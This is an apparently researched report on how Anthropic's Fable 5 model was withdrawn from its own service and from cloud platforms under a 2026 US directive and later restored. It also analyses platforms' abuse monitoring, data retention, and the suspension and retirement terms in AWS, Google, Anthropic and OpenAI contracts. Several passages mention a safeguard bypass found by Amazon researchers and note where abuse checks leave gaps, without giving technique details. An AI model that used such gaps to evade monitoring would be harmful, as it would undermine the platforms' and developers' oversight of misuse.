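Google and Microsoft left far fewer public records of the withdrawal. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) have an entry for Fable 5 on June 9 but none for its suspension or return, although Google uses the same notes to announce model retirements. Google may have told customers on its service-health page or by email. In late July, Gerstenhaber's launch post still did not mention the suspension.

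The evidence that Fable 5 went offline on Google Cloud is mostly indirect. Anthropic said on June 12 that it was removing access for all users, and on June 30 it promised to re-enable access on Google Cloud. Neither statement gives a time or makes clear whether Google cut the model off itself, as Amazon did, or gave Anthropic a way to do so.

Microsoft may not have needed to do anything to withdraw Fable 5 from Foundry. If Anthropic served Foundry's customers from its own servers in June, as it did in November, switching the model off there would have removed it from Foundry at the same time. The dispute does not seem to have changed Microsoft's plans. On June 29, with Fable 5 still offline, Microsoft announced that Claude in Foundry was generally available and advertised "true frontier model choice", according to Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies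 on Foundry* (2026).

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every service at once, so customers could not fall back on a second supplier of the same model. A customer that had set up Claude Platform on AWS in case Bedrock failed would have lost Fable 5 on both. Customers needed to fall back on a different model, such as Opus 4.8, which was still available on the same services.

### Work already under way

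Neither Anthropic nor Amazon explained in its notice what would happen to work in progress. A long session is a series of separate requests, so it would have failed at the first request sent after the service stopped accepting them. An answer the model was still writing at the cutoff might have finished or broken off, depending on how the company running the servers carried out the stop.

The journalist Burns lost access to Fable 5 while he was writing about the directive, according to a published summary of his article, *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5*.

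The withdrawal probably disrupted agents more than it did journalists. Some customers may have started long jobs on Friday afternoon and gone home, so nobody would have noticed when the model stopped responding. The software company Notion limited the disruption for its customers by moving the custom agents they had built on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026).

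Some companies may also have been using Fable 5 without choosing to. The National Law Review article warns about software that automatically adopts the newest model, and recommends checking model names, aliases and fallback rules for anything that still points to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

### The return

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 the government approved access for a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count. Officials and Anthropic could restore access to Mythos 5 for only some users because they had a list of named organisations. They had no such list for Fable 5, which hundreds of millions of people had access to, according to Anthropic.

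The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic, working with the government, had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notification and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic concedes that the classifier also catches more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. According to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026), an announcement by the software company Vercel, the model itself did not change. Changing the screening around the model was therefore enough to end the dispute, and Sacks says the administration had offered Amodei the choice of a fix before it issued the directive. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have built a fix in the time available on June 12, since the work took up to two and a half weeks.

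On June 30 Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return to its direct service on July 1 and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". This wording suggests that the clouds would come second, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* presented the return in that order.

On Bedrock, at least, there was hardly any delay. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a successful request at 15:50 Japanese time on July 1. That was 2:50 am in New York and ten minutes to midnight on June 30 in San Francisco, where Anthropic has its headquarters. Bedrock may even have been ahead of the direct service, for which there is a date, July 1, but no hour. (Some secondary articles date the return to June 18 or July 5. The first is almost certainly wrong, because AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5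 Status*, a page of automated checks on Anthropic's API and the aggregator OpenRouter, still showed the model offline on June 20. The Japanese test rules out the second.)

Classmethod, a Japanese firm that resells Claude, found that Fable 5 had only partly returned to Bedrock. Amazon listed the model as active in five Regions, up from two, but no longer in Stockholm, one of the original Regions. Requests sent through the group of US Regions worked. Three attempts through the global route, which can send a request to any Region, ended in an unexplained internal error, and an attempt on that route from Tokyo failed with a message about data-retention settings. In every Region tested, Bedrock's newer endpoint, Mantle, returned an error saying that the model did not exist. Amazon's June 9 launch post had used Mantle in its first code example, so a customer that had copied the example would still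 have been unable to use Fable 5 on July 1, although the model was available again through the older endpoint.

The table sets out the dates for each service, in Eastern time.

| Service | Who ran the model | Evidence of the stop | Evidence of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's direct service | Anthropic | Status notice, June 12, 8:50 pm | July 1, hour unknown |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Status notice, June 12, 9:26 pm | Classmethod's test, July 1, 2:50 am; other routes still failing |
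| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic's statement of June 12, covering all customers | After June 30, exact date unknown |
| Google Cloud | Google | Anthropic's statement of June 12; no entry in Google's release notes | After June 30, exact date unknown |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, probably | Anthropic's statement of June 12 | After June 30, exact date unknown |

On July 1, Anthropic added a line to its post announcing that access was restored. Anthropic did not name the services, so the last three may have returned that day or somewhat later.

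Anthropic also proposed in the post a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An agreed score might have shortened the argument on June 12. But the proposal, as Anthropic outlined it, covers how developers should respond to a jailbreak, not who would take a model off a platform or how fast.

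Fable 5's quick return to Bedrock suggests that Amazon never deleted its copies. The model was answering requests again within a day of the end of the controls, and in more Regions than before. Amazon could have installed fresh copies in advance, since Anthropic's negotiations with the government had lasted more than two weeks and given both companies time to prepare. The simpler explanation is that "revoke access" meant refusing requests and leaving the weights in place. If so, the model stayed in Amazon's data centres for those eighteen days, and Amazon had the technical means to turn it back on.

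## When can the cloud platform suspend a customer or withdraw a model?

Technical control alone is a poor guide to when a platform will act. In June 2026, Amazon controlled both the machines and the customer accounts, yet it seems to have left Fable 5 on sale for a day after its own researchers found a way past the safeguards. A platform first has to notice a problem, and then it needs a right to act under its agreement with the customer, who may have built a business on the model.

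### What Amazon can see on Bedrock

Suppose someone steals the travel insurer's access key and uses it to have Claude write phishing emails. The requests carry valid credentials, so they look like the insurer's own until a person or program examines their content.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock by default follows a "zero operator access" model, which is meant to keep Amazon's staff from seeing customers' prompts and answers. Automated checks may still scan the traffic for violations of Amazon's rules or those of the model's developer, so Amazon polices Anthropic's usage policy on Bedrock as well as its own.

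An automated check can block a request while the model is handling it. Fable 5 on Bedrock has such classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and AWS warns that the model refuses requests much more often than earlier Claude models. A refusal arrives with the code that normally signals success, plus a note giving the reason. The insurer's software has to look for that note, or it may treat the refusal as an ordinary answer.

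AWS can also check a stored copy of the traffic afterwards, which it calls offline abuse detection. This is too late to block an answer, but it can reveal a pattern, such as one account trying fifty versions of the same jailbreak. It only works if Bedrock has stored the traffic, and for many models Bedrock stores nothing. For example, Bedrock keeps no Claude Opus 4.8 prompts or answers for review, whatever settings the customer chooses, according to AWS's *Data retention*. If the thief used Opus 4.8, Amazon would have to catch the phishing emails as they went through Bedrock or notice something odd about the account.

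By autumn 2026, Amazon had made exceptions for two groups of models. When a classifier flags traffic to OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight gpt-oss family, Bedrock keeps that traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it. Eligible customers can ask AWS for an exemption. For Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, Bedrock keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and Amazon's staff may read some of it.

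It is slightly unclear how much human reviewers may read. AWS limits human review to traffic flagged by a classifier in its guide to abuse detection, but reserves the right to review "any request" to these models in its guide to data retention. The abuse detection guide may describe what Amazon normally does, and the data retention guide what the customer has agreed to. An insurer whose prompts contain medical details would do better to plan for the possibility that any request could be reviewed.

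A separate rule covers images that appear to show child sexual abuse. Bedrock may block a request containing such an image and return an error, and AWS may store and review the image and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or another authority.

Customers have to opt in to the Fable rules. Bedrock has a setting called the data retention mode, with levels that range from storing nothing to sharing traffic with the developer. Each model requires a minimum level, which is aws_review for Fable 5 and 5.1. If the insurer doesn't change the setting, its requests to these models fail. The setting applies to one Region at a time, which probably explains why Classmethod's request from Tokyo on July 1 ended in a message about data retention.

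### From Anthropic's reviewers to Amazon's

At launch, by contrast, Anthropic was supposed to receive the data. The security research firm Securosis quoted Amazon's launch post, which told customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary once they opted in. Fable 5 accepted only the provider_data_share mode, under which customers consented to Anthropic receiving their prompts and answers, to 30 days of retention and to human review.

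Securosis objected that regulated companies and European organisations used Bedrock precisely to keep their prompts away from the developer, and that Amazon had given their security teams no warning. It also pointed out that Anthropic's support article placed the retained data inside the customer's AWS environment, while Amazon said the data would leave it. Securosis thought both could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read the data in Amazon's storage. The Securosis article is a polemic, but its main complaint is based on Amazon's own statements.

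Amazon has since changed the rule. Under the newer aws_review mode, Amazon keeps the data, does any human review itself, and shares none of the data with the developer. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS now labels provider_data_share a legacy mode, and choosing it no longer leads to any sharing. Customers who chose it in June can keep using Fable 5 without changing anything.

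The permission those customers gave remains in effect, though. AWS says it does not share content with developers "today", and it ranks the old mode above the new one because the old mode permits more. If AWS resumed sharing, customers that had kept the June setting might already have agreed to it. AWS recommends switching to the new mode, which seems sensible.

The change leaves Anthropic with much less evidence. Under the June rule, it might have found the thief's phishing emails itself. Now it can't read the content of Bedrock requests, flagged or not. Under the service terms of May 2026, AWS may still give a developer information about a customer's use of the developer's model, but not the customer's content. Anthropic might therefore learn that the insurer's usage had tripled overnight without learning why. Its licence for Bedrock customers lets it suspend those who break its usage policy,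 as AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* shows, but Amazon would hold the best evidence of a breach.

On Claude Platform on AWS, by contrast, Anthropic runs the service, handles the traffic under its own terms, and is in a better position than Amazon to notice misuse. The two companies may exchange information about accounts and usage. If the thief had stolen a key for this service, Amazon would probably have had to wait to hear about it from Anthropic.

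### The exemption for some enterprises

Customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until December 31, 2026, according to AWS. After that date, Bedrock will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated offline checks, as it does for everyone else.

Until the exemption ends, Bedrock has no stored Fable traffic from these customers to review. The classifiers that block requests as they arrive presumably still apply, but if a jailbreak got past them, Amazon would have little to study beyond whatever the customer had logged.

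According to AWS, Anthropic manages eligibility for zero data retention on Claude models, and customers have to ask their Anthropic representative for it. Anthropic can therefore influence whose traffic Amazon keeps, even though it can't see the traffic on Bedrock.

The programme plans two features for after December 31 that would give customers more control over the stored data. Customers could manage the encryption key that unlocks the data, or supply their own storage for it. Either feature could make retention acceptable to a bank or a hospital. But a customer under suspicion might withdraw the key or empty the storage before the checks have run. Cutting off that customer's access to the model would be a natural penalty, but Amazon has not announced such a rule.

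### Google and Microsoft

Google seems to have had a similar system for Vertex AI. An unofficial copy of Google Cloud's *abuse monitoring* guide, from mid-2025 or earlier, describes storing flagged prompts for up to 30 days. Authorised Google employees could read them and ask the customer for an explanation. If the customer did not fix the problem, or the abuse was severe or repeated, Google could suspend or end the customer's access to Vertex AI or to Google Cloud services generally. Customers could ask to opt out of prompt logging.

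Google kept this data in the region or group of regions the customer had selected. Bedrock stores it where it processed the request. For Fable 5, that can be almost anywhere, because customers in Europe can reach the model only through the global route. The copy of Google's guide consulted here is old, and Google has since renamed the product. It is also unclear whether the same checks cover Claude and other partner models.

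On Microsoft's cloud, who checks for misuse depends on the model. Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry, so it presumably does the checking there. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft probably does. How long Microsoft keeps the traffic, and whether its staff read it, depends on its own rules, which can't be inferred from Amazon's.

### Suspending one customer

Amazon's right to cut off the insurer comes mainly from the customer agreement that AWS (2026) last updated on June 1. Clause 4.1 allows Amazon to suspend a customer or an end user if it "reasonably" determines that one of several grounds applies:

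- The customer's or an end user's use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to any third party.
- The use could harm Amazon's systems or those of other customers, expose Amazon or anyone else to liability, or be fraudulent.
- The customer or an end user is in material breach of the agreement, or the customer has not paid.
- The customer is insolvent or has stopped operating normally.

Amazon's right to suspend is much broader than the one in the midnight example's invented contract, which allowed an immediate cut-off only for unpaid bills or abuse. Amazon can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the use could be fraudulent, without showing that anyone has been harmed. It must give notice, but the suspension can take effect as soon as it does.

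The thief's phishing emails would clearly be grounds for suspension, even though the insurer had nothing to do with them. Under clause 2.1, a customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, authorised or not, unless Amazon's breach caused it. The insurer might well want the suspension anyway, since it would also be paying for the thief's requests.

Clause 4.1 lets Amazon suspend access to "any portion or all of the Services". Amazon could cut the insurer off from one model, from Bedrock, or from its whole cloud account, which might also hold the claims database and the company's website. The agreement does not require Amazon to choose the narrowest of these. A company that runs everything on one account therefore risks a much larger disruption than one that keeps its AI work in a separate account, though Amazon could suspend both accounts if it had grounds.

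Amazon probably starts with an email in ordinary cases. AWS says that when its abuse detection finds a potential violation, it may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using Bedrock. If the customer breaks the rules or does not reply, Amazon may then suspend access to any model or to all of Bedrock. A small firm could lose access to its model because the address on its account belongs to an engineer who has left.

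AWS has a slower procedure for forbidden content. In its August 2025 service terms, it commits to notifying a customer whose content breaks the law or a material term (AWS, 2025). If the customer does not deal with the problem within two business days, AWS may disable the content, or suspend the services if it cannot disable the content any other way. It can act without prior notice if the content is illegal or threatens the services, or if it receives an official order or request.

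The insurer might try to rely on those two days, since AWS treats what a model generates as the customer's own content, and the service terms override the customer agreement where the two conflict. Amazon would probably reply that they don't conflict, because the two-day rule covers removing content and clause 4.1 covers how the customer uses the service. An account that is sending out phishing emails raises both issues. Amazon's reading seems the better one, so a customer can't count on having two days.

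A customer that Amazon suspends still owes any fees billed for the period and gets no credits for the lost service. Amazon may end the agreement immediately if the problem cannot be fixed, or 30 days after the suspension if the customer has not fixed it by then. Customers who leave on ordinary terms have 30 days to retrieve their data, but customers terminated in this way do not have that right. The agreement also excludes liability for the services being unavailable, and limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the services concerned over the previous 12 months. An insurer that was wrongly suspended could perhaps get its access back, but would struggle to recover the cost of a week without its claims assistant.

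Under an archived version of Google Cloud's acceptable use policy, Google may suspend or terminate the services concerned if a customer breaks the policy. The policy also covers agents, so a customer cannot argue that its payout agent broke the rules by itself.

According to an older Google help page, which may be out of date, Google emails a project's owner about a problem and may suspend the project if the owner does not respond in time. (A project is Google's container for one customer's resources and permissions.) Google may suspend the project without warning if the violation creates an emergency security issue. Customers can appeal, and Google usually answers within two business days. Google added a section to its suspension terms in October 2024, according to a Google Cloud change summary.

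When Google suspends a cloud project, it shuts down the work already running there and users lose access to the project, according to Google Cloud's *project suspension guidelines*. If the insurer ran its payout agent on servers in the same project as its access to Claude, a suspension would stop the agent's program as well as its access to the model. If the program ran in another project or on the insurer's own computers, it would lose the model but keep its bank login.

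Google can also suspend an individual user, and if that person is the sole owner of a project, the project is suspended too. An insurer whose claims assistant runs in a project with one owner could lose the assistant over something that person did elsewhere on Google's cloud. Naming a second owner is an easy precaution.

### Withdrawing a model from everyone

The customer agreement contains much less about removing a model than about removing a customer. Under clause 1.5, AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a "material functionality" of a generally available service that the customer is using. It owes only as much notice as is reasonably practicable if it has to act because of an emergency, a risk of harm to itself or its services, a claim or lost licence involving someone else's intellectual property, or a legal requirement.

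One Claude model probably does not count as a material functionality of Bedrock, which offers many models. AWS also classes models from other companies as "third-party content", and Anthropic, not Amazon, sells Claude on Bedrock. Amazon itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, so a customer might have a slightly better argument for those. A cautious insurer would assume that the 12-month promise covers the end of Bedrock but not the loss of a particular model.

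Under these terms, customers would have had a weak case if Amazon had pulled Fable 5 on Thursday, June 11, when it knew about the bypass but had neither an order nor a request from Anthropic. The 12-month promise may not have covered the model. If it did, Amazon could have claimed an emergency, though the exception for risk of harm would not have fit well, because it covers harm to Amazon and its services, and the bypass mainly threatened other people's software. Even if a customer had won that argument, the agreement would have excluded compensation for the model being unavailable. So Amazon's customer terms probably weren't what stopped it from acting. Its agreement with Anthropic may have been, or Amazon may have thought the flaw was too small to justify pulling the model.

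By Friday evening Amazon had stronger grounds for withdrawing the model, because Anthropic had asked it to stop and the government had issued a directive. The directive was addressed to Anthropic, but Amazon ran the Bedrock copy and was serving foreign users from it, so it probably had legal reasons of its own to stop. If Anthropic's request also ended Amazon's licence to offer the model, the exception for lost licences would have applied too.

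Clause 5.2 allows Amazon to end a customer's entire agreement immediately if Amazon's relationship with a company that supplies technology for the services ends, or if that relationship requires Amazon to change how it provides the technology. Amazon may do the same to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request is less than an order, so an official's phone call might be enough. The clause covers ending agreements, not withdrawing models, but a customer would find it hard to object to losing one model when Amazon could have ended the whole agreement.

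On paper, Amazon can remove a model from Bedrock if the developer asks, if a government asks, or if Amazon itself sees an emergency. The customer terms do not require the developer's consent. But those terms cover only what Amazon owes its customers, so a developer whose model was removed would turn to its own contract with Amazon.

Amazon must give 12 months' notice before it drops a material feature, but it can end a customer's whole agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. The 30-day right is probably useless for withdrawing a popular model, because Amazon would have to close thousands of accounts. But if Amazon can wait a month, it can use this right to remove a single unwelcome customer without having to prove anything.

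Some services come with weaker promises of continued access. AWS may discontinue Claude Platform on AWS at any time, and promises prior notice only where practicable. For previews (early versions released for testing), AWS reserved the right in 2025 to suspend or end access at any time.

Google also treats previews differently. Its cloud deprecation policy, detailed in each customer's agreement, excludes services that are not yet generally available. The OpenAI models on Google Cloud were still previews in late November 2026, so a company that had moved its claims assistant from GPT on Azure to GPT on Google Cloud would have had no protection under the policy if Google had dropped the model.

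The table compares the three platforms. The entries for Google's abuse checks come from the 2025 copy, and the entries for Google's notice rules come from the older help page.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic kept for abuse checks | Fable 5 and 5.1: all, up to 30 days. OpenAI models: flagged traffic, up to 30 days. Opus 4.8: none | Flagged prompts, up to 30 days; partner models uncertain | Claude: Anthropic processes the data. OpenAI models: depends on Microsoft's rules |
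| Who may read it | Amazon's staff, for Fable 5 and 5.1 | Authorised Google staff | Claude: presumably Anthropic. OpenAI models: depends on Microsoft's rules |
| Grounds for suspending a customer | Security risk, possible fraud or liability, breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Breach of the acceptable use policy or terms of service | Depends on the customer's agreement |
| Warning before suspension | Notice, with immediate effect; often an email inquiry first | Email first; none in an emergency security issue | Depends on the customer's agreement |
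| Withdrawing a whole model | 12 months' notice for a material functionality, which may not cover a single model; less in an emergency or to comply with the law | Deprecation policy in the customer's agreement; previews excluded | Claude: Anthropic can stop serving it. Microsoft's own rights depend on its agreements |

### Planned retirement

Most models leave a platform more slowly, through retirement. Amazon changed its retirement policy on September 7, 2026, but the old rules still apply to models that launched on Bedrock before that date, including Fable 5.

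Under the old policy, a model stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months before its end-of-life date, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Requests to the model fail after that date. The developer moves the model into a "Legacy" state at least six months before the end-of-life date, and those six months can count toward the 12. For models retiring after February 1, 2026, the Legacy period has two parts, and the developer may raise the price during the second, which lasts at least three months.

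AWS's new policy no longer guarantees every model 12 months on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, each model's information page gives the earliest possible end-of-life date, where one applies, and a Legacy period, which is six months for most models and 45 days for the others. A business therefore has to check that page before building on a model to know how long it would have to replace it.

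Amazon usually sets the retirement dates for models on Bedrock, but it has agreed to retire one, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, under OpenAI's own terms. Those terms include exceptions for safety or compliance, and the model has no minimum period on Bedrock. Its customers can therefore read in advance that it may be withdrawn in an emergency, whereas Fable 5's customers found this out when it happened. AWS gives Fable 5 an end-of-life date no earlier than June 9, 2027, exactly a year after its launch, but the model was unavailable on Bedrock for much of its first month. The minimum evidently protects customers against retirement but not against an emergency withdrawal.

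During the Legacy period, new customers can't start using the model, and existing customers may lose access before the period ends if they go 15 days without using it. This is a problem for a company that keeps an older model only as a fallback. If the insurer's main model failed in the third week, its software might try to switch to a Legacy model that Amazon no longer let it use.

Customers also don't always get six months. Claude 3 Haiku entered the Legacy state in Amazon's main US and European Regions on March 10, 2026, and reached its end of life there on September 10. In Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, it entered the Legacy state on October 10 and was due to end on November 13, which is 34 days. Customers in Zurich and São Paulo got 31 days, and those in Canada 43. Several other old Claude models had similarly short periods in some Regions. These periods are well short of the "at least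 6 months" stated in the same document. AWS does not explain the difference. It may have thought the earlier retirement elsewhere was warning enough, or it may have told those customers by email.

Developers do not always choose these dates. On September 30, 2026, Amazon moved 26 models from nine companies into the Legacy state, including Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemma 3, all with an end-of-life date of March 30, 2027. Nine companies are very unlikely to have picked the same two dates independently, so Amazon probably decided on its own to withdraw this group of mostly open-weight models. This is the clearest sign so far of a platform withdrawing models without a request from their developers. Amazon gave six months' notice, and customers who want to keep an open-weight model can run it elsewhere.

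AWS warns that its end-of-life dates for models may differ from those of developers such as Anthropic, and that only its own dates apply on Bedrock. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached its end of life on Bedrock on October 14, 2026, in Regions including Northern Virginia and Tokyo, but Anthropic still listed it for the Google-run service in November. A customer with accounts on both clouds could probably have kept using the model for a while by sending its requests to Google instead.

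Existing Bedrock customers can use Claude Opus 4.1 until January 8, 2027. In November, the model was already missing from Anthropic's list for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs itself. This comparison is rougher because that service may never have offered the model.

An end-of-life date is not always final. On Bedrock, requests to a retired model fail "unless there is a private arrangement" between the customer and the developer for continued access. An insurer that needed another three months would have to ask Anthropic first, and Amazon would still have to run the model.

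## What do the developers' contracts say about emergency suspension?

When the travel insurer started using Claude on Bedrock, it accepted a contract with Anthropic in addition to its agreement with Amazon. The Anthropic contract lets Anthropic suspend the insurer. But Amazon runs the machines, so whether a suspension takes effect depends on a separate contract between Anthropic and Amazon, which the insurer has probably never seen.

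### Who sells the model

Amazon publishes the terms for other companies' models on Bedrock. The June 4, 2026 copy lists Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Cohere and Stability AI as selling their own models, and a customer that uses one accepts the developer's licence. Amazon itself sells the models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, NVIDIA and OpenAI, mostly under the open licences that those developers published with the weights.

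Whether a developer has a service to suspend depends on who the seller is. Anthropic has a contract with each Bedrock customer and can invoke its suspension clause. OpenAI provides no service to a customer that runs its open-weight gpt-oss models on Bedrock. It could complain that the customer had broken the model's usage policy, but only Amazon could cut the customer off, under Amazon's own terms.

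The June list predates Fable 5 by five days, but AWS has since published a page on the model. As of November 4, 2026, that page described Fable 5 as a third-party model billed through AWS Marketplace, with charges listed under the model provider rather than Bedrock. So Anthropic is almost certainly the seller of Fable 5 too.

It is less clear who sells OpenAI's private models on Bedrock. A general statement in the June list names Amazon as the seller of OpenAI's models there, but the specific terms cover only the gpt-oss family. Amazon probably sells GPT-5.5 too, in which case a Bedrock customer may have no contract with OpenAI. OpenAI has kept some influence, since Amazon retires GPT-6.1 Sol on OpenAI's terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance.

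Like its Bedrock terms, Anthropic's terms for Google's Vertex AI, dated March 19, 2024, were an agreement between Anthropic and the customer, even though Google ran the service (Anthropic, 2024). This edition is old, but Anthropic probably still contracts with these customers directly.

Microsoft uses both arrangements in Foundry. Anthropic sells and runs Claude there, so it has both the right and the means to suspend a customer. For models labelled "sold by Azure", which include xAI's Grok, Microsoft is the seller and includes the licence in the customer's ordinary Foundry agreement. Microsoft names xAI as a third-party beneficiary, which lets xAI enforce its acceptable use policy even though it isn't a party to that agreement. xAI could presumably sue a customer that used Grok for fraud, but a lawsuit would be far too slow in an emergency, so xAI would have to ask Microsoft to act.

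### Anthropic's suspension clause

Anthropic's contract for Bedrock customers dates from August 18, 2025. It is nearly a copy of the one for direct customers, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, down to a reference to Anthropic API keys, which Bedrock customers don't need. In clause I.3 of both, Anthropic may suspend "any portion or all" of a customer's access if it reasonably believes or determines that:

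- there is a risk to, or an attack on, any of Anthropic's services;
- the customer or one of its users is breaking the law, Anthropic's policies, or its restrictions on matters such as building a competing product;
- serving the customer is illegal, or would materially increase Anthropic's costs.

Anthropic may also suspend a customer if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide the service. For instance, if Amazon ended Anthropic's access to Bedrock, Anthropic could suspend the insurer and owe it nothing.

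The cost-related ground for suspension has no obvious connection to safety. Read literally, it would let Anthropic suspend a customer because the price of computing had gone up.

Anthropic only has to make reasonable efforts to give written notice before suspending access, and there is no minimum notice period. It must also make reasonable efforts to restore access once the cause is resolved. It accepts no liability for anything the customer loses during the suspension.

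The thief who used the insurer's key to write phishing emails is an easy case, because the insurer is responsible for all activity under its account and Anthropic could also call the theft an attack on its services. The contract's definition of the insurer's users doesn't include the thief, since it covers the insurer's own customers and end users. The insurer must also tell Anthropic promptly if it believes that someone has broken into the account.

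The government directive of June 12 also fits the clause reasonably well. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it could reasonably believe that serving almost any business would be illegal. An American firm with only American staff and users might have argued that serving it was still lawful. But it would have had to show that Anthropic's belief was unreasonable, and even then the contract allowed very little compensation. Another clause forbids customers to give access to people whom US export law excludes, so a customer that had kept Fable 5 that weekend would have had to block its own foreign users.

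Clause I.3 is harder to apply to a flaw that Anthropic discovers by itself. Suppose one of its models turns out to give usable help with a nerve agent, but no government has ordered anything, the insurer has broken no rule, and the model still settles ferry claims correctly. The danger is to the public, whereas the first ground in clause I.3 covers risks to Anthropic's services. Anthropic could argue that anyone extracting this information is attacking the service, or that some law forbids it to keep providing the model, but neither argument easily justifies cutting off a travel insurer. Amazon's agreement with its customers is broader on this point because it covers security risks to third parties.

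Anthropic would surely withdraw the model anyway, and the insurer could do little about it. The contract does not promise any particular model. Anthropic provides its services "as available" and does not warrant that they will run without interruption.

A small difference in the insurer's favour is that the sentence freeing Anthropic from all liability covers only suspensions on the listed grounds. A suspension on any other ground would fall under the contract's ordinary limit, which excludes lost business and caps any claim at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. The insurer would first have to spend 45 days trying to settle informally. It could then go to arbitration, in Dublin for a European customer or in San Francisco for an American one, but by then it would have replaced the model.

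Anthropic can end the contract without a reason by giving 30 days' notice. It can end the contract immediately, with notice, if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to serve the customer.

### A right without a switch

On its direct service, Anthropic can carry out a suspension as soon as it decides on one. On Bedrock, it has the same contractual right but needs Amazon to carry out the suspension. The customer's contract doesn't explain how Anthropic would get Amazon to act. In June, Anthropic asked Amazon to suspend access for all customers at once.

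Anthropic may not be able to notify a Bedrock customer of a suspension directly. Its contract lets it send electronic notices to the address the customer has provided, but a Bedrock customer doesn't need an Anthropic account and so may not have given Anthropic an address. Anthropic can also post general communications on its website, but if the insurer's requests start to fail, its engineers are more likely to look at the AWS status page, where Amazon announced the June suspension.

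Anthropic can at least request information from Bedrock customers, who must cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. A customer that refused would break a term whose breach justifies suspension. These requests matter because Amazon shows Anthropic so little. If a victim of the phishing emails told Anthropic that the emails seemed to come from the insurer, Anthropic could question the insurer without having seen any prompts. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it would still need Amazon to cut the insurer off.

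Cohere, a Canadian developer of models for businesses, deals with the same difficulty by working through the customer. Under its July 2025 terms for models sold through other companies' platforms, the platform hosts and manages the service. Cohere receives usage figures from the platform, but no customer data except in support cases. If one of the insurer's end users breaks the terms, the insurer must tell Cohere immediately and follow its instructions, which may include cutting off that user's access. This is quick if the customer is honest, but it doesn't help when the customer is the one breaking the terms.

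Under its Bedrock terms of April 2024, Stability AI, which makes image models, may suspend or change the service without notice if that is needed to mitigate misuse or deal with an emergency, among other reasons. Notice of a suspension for breaking the terms goes through the customer's AWS account, so Stability AI doesn't need the customer's address.

Stability also disclaims liability to the customer "or to any third party, other than AWS" for changing or discontinuing the service. The exception is rare public evidence of Stability's private agreement with Amazon. Stability seems to have made Amazon some promise about keeping its models available, or at least its lawyers didn't want to rule that out. If Anthropic has made Amazon a similar promise, withdrawing a model early could cost it money even though its customers would have no claim.

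### Anthropic's right to look

Anthropic has given itself more room to look for misuse. An earlier, undated edition of its *Service Specific Terms* stated that Anthropic's technology gave it no access to customers' instances on Amazon's and Google's clouds (their own parts of the cloud service) or to the content in them. By November 7, 2026, Anthropic had added an exception for "Covered Models". It can designate any model as covered, and Fable 5 presumably is.

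Customers of a Covered Model agree that Anthropic may keep their prompts and the model's answers and review them for safety, including when they use the model through a cloud platform. They also agree to confirm this to the platform. These terms override any earlier promise by Anthropic to store nothing, but Anthropic evidently still makes exceptions, such as the temporary one for some enterprises on Bedrock.

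Amazon no longer shares Fable 5 content with Anthropic, so Anthropic apparently holds a right that it is not currently using on Bedrock. In an emergency, Amazon could therefore resume sharing without Anthropic first having to change its contract with the insurer.

In the same document, Anthropic warns that it is not responsible for the platforms' actions, and that changes to a platform may materially affect a customer's use of Claude. If Amazon made a change that left the insurer without Claude, the insurer would have to seek a remedy from Amazon, whose own terms offer very little.

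Customers of restricted models have the weakest protection. Anthropic can limit some models to approved participants in a programme, and the trusted partners who received Mythos 5 were probably such participants. It may end the programme, or one customer's place in it, with only the notice the programme's terms require, which may be none.

### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI has given itself fewer grounds for suspension than Anthropic. Under version v.050125 of its agreement with business customers, apparently from May 2025, OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if suspension or limits are necessary to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". It may also suspend a customer whose payment is late. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, but can act without warning where reasonably necessary.

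OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to tailor its response to a Security Emergency narrowly and to help the customer regain access. If the problem comes from one person's account within the customer's organisation, OpenAI first asks the customer to suspend that account, and suspends it itself only if the customer fails to act promptly. Anthropic makes no comparable promise to keep a suspension narrow.

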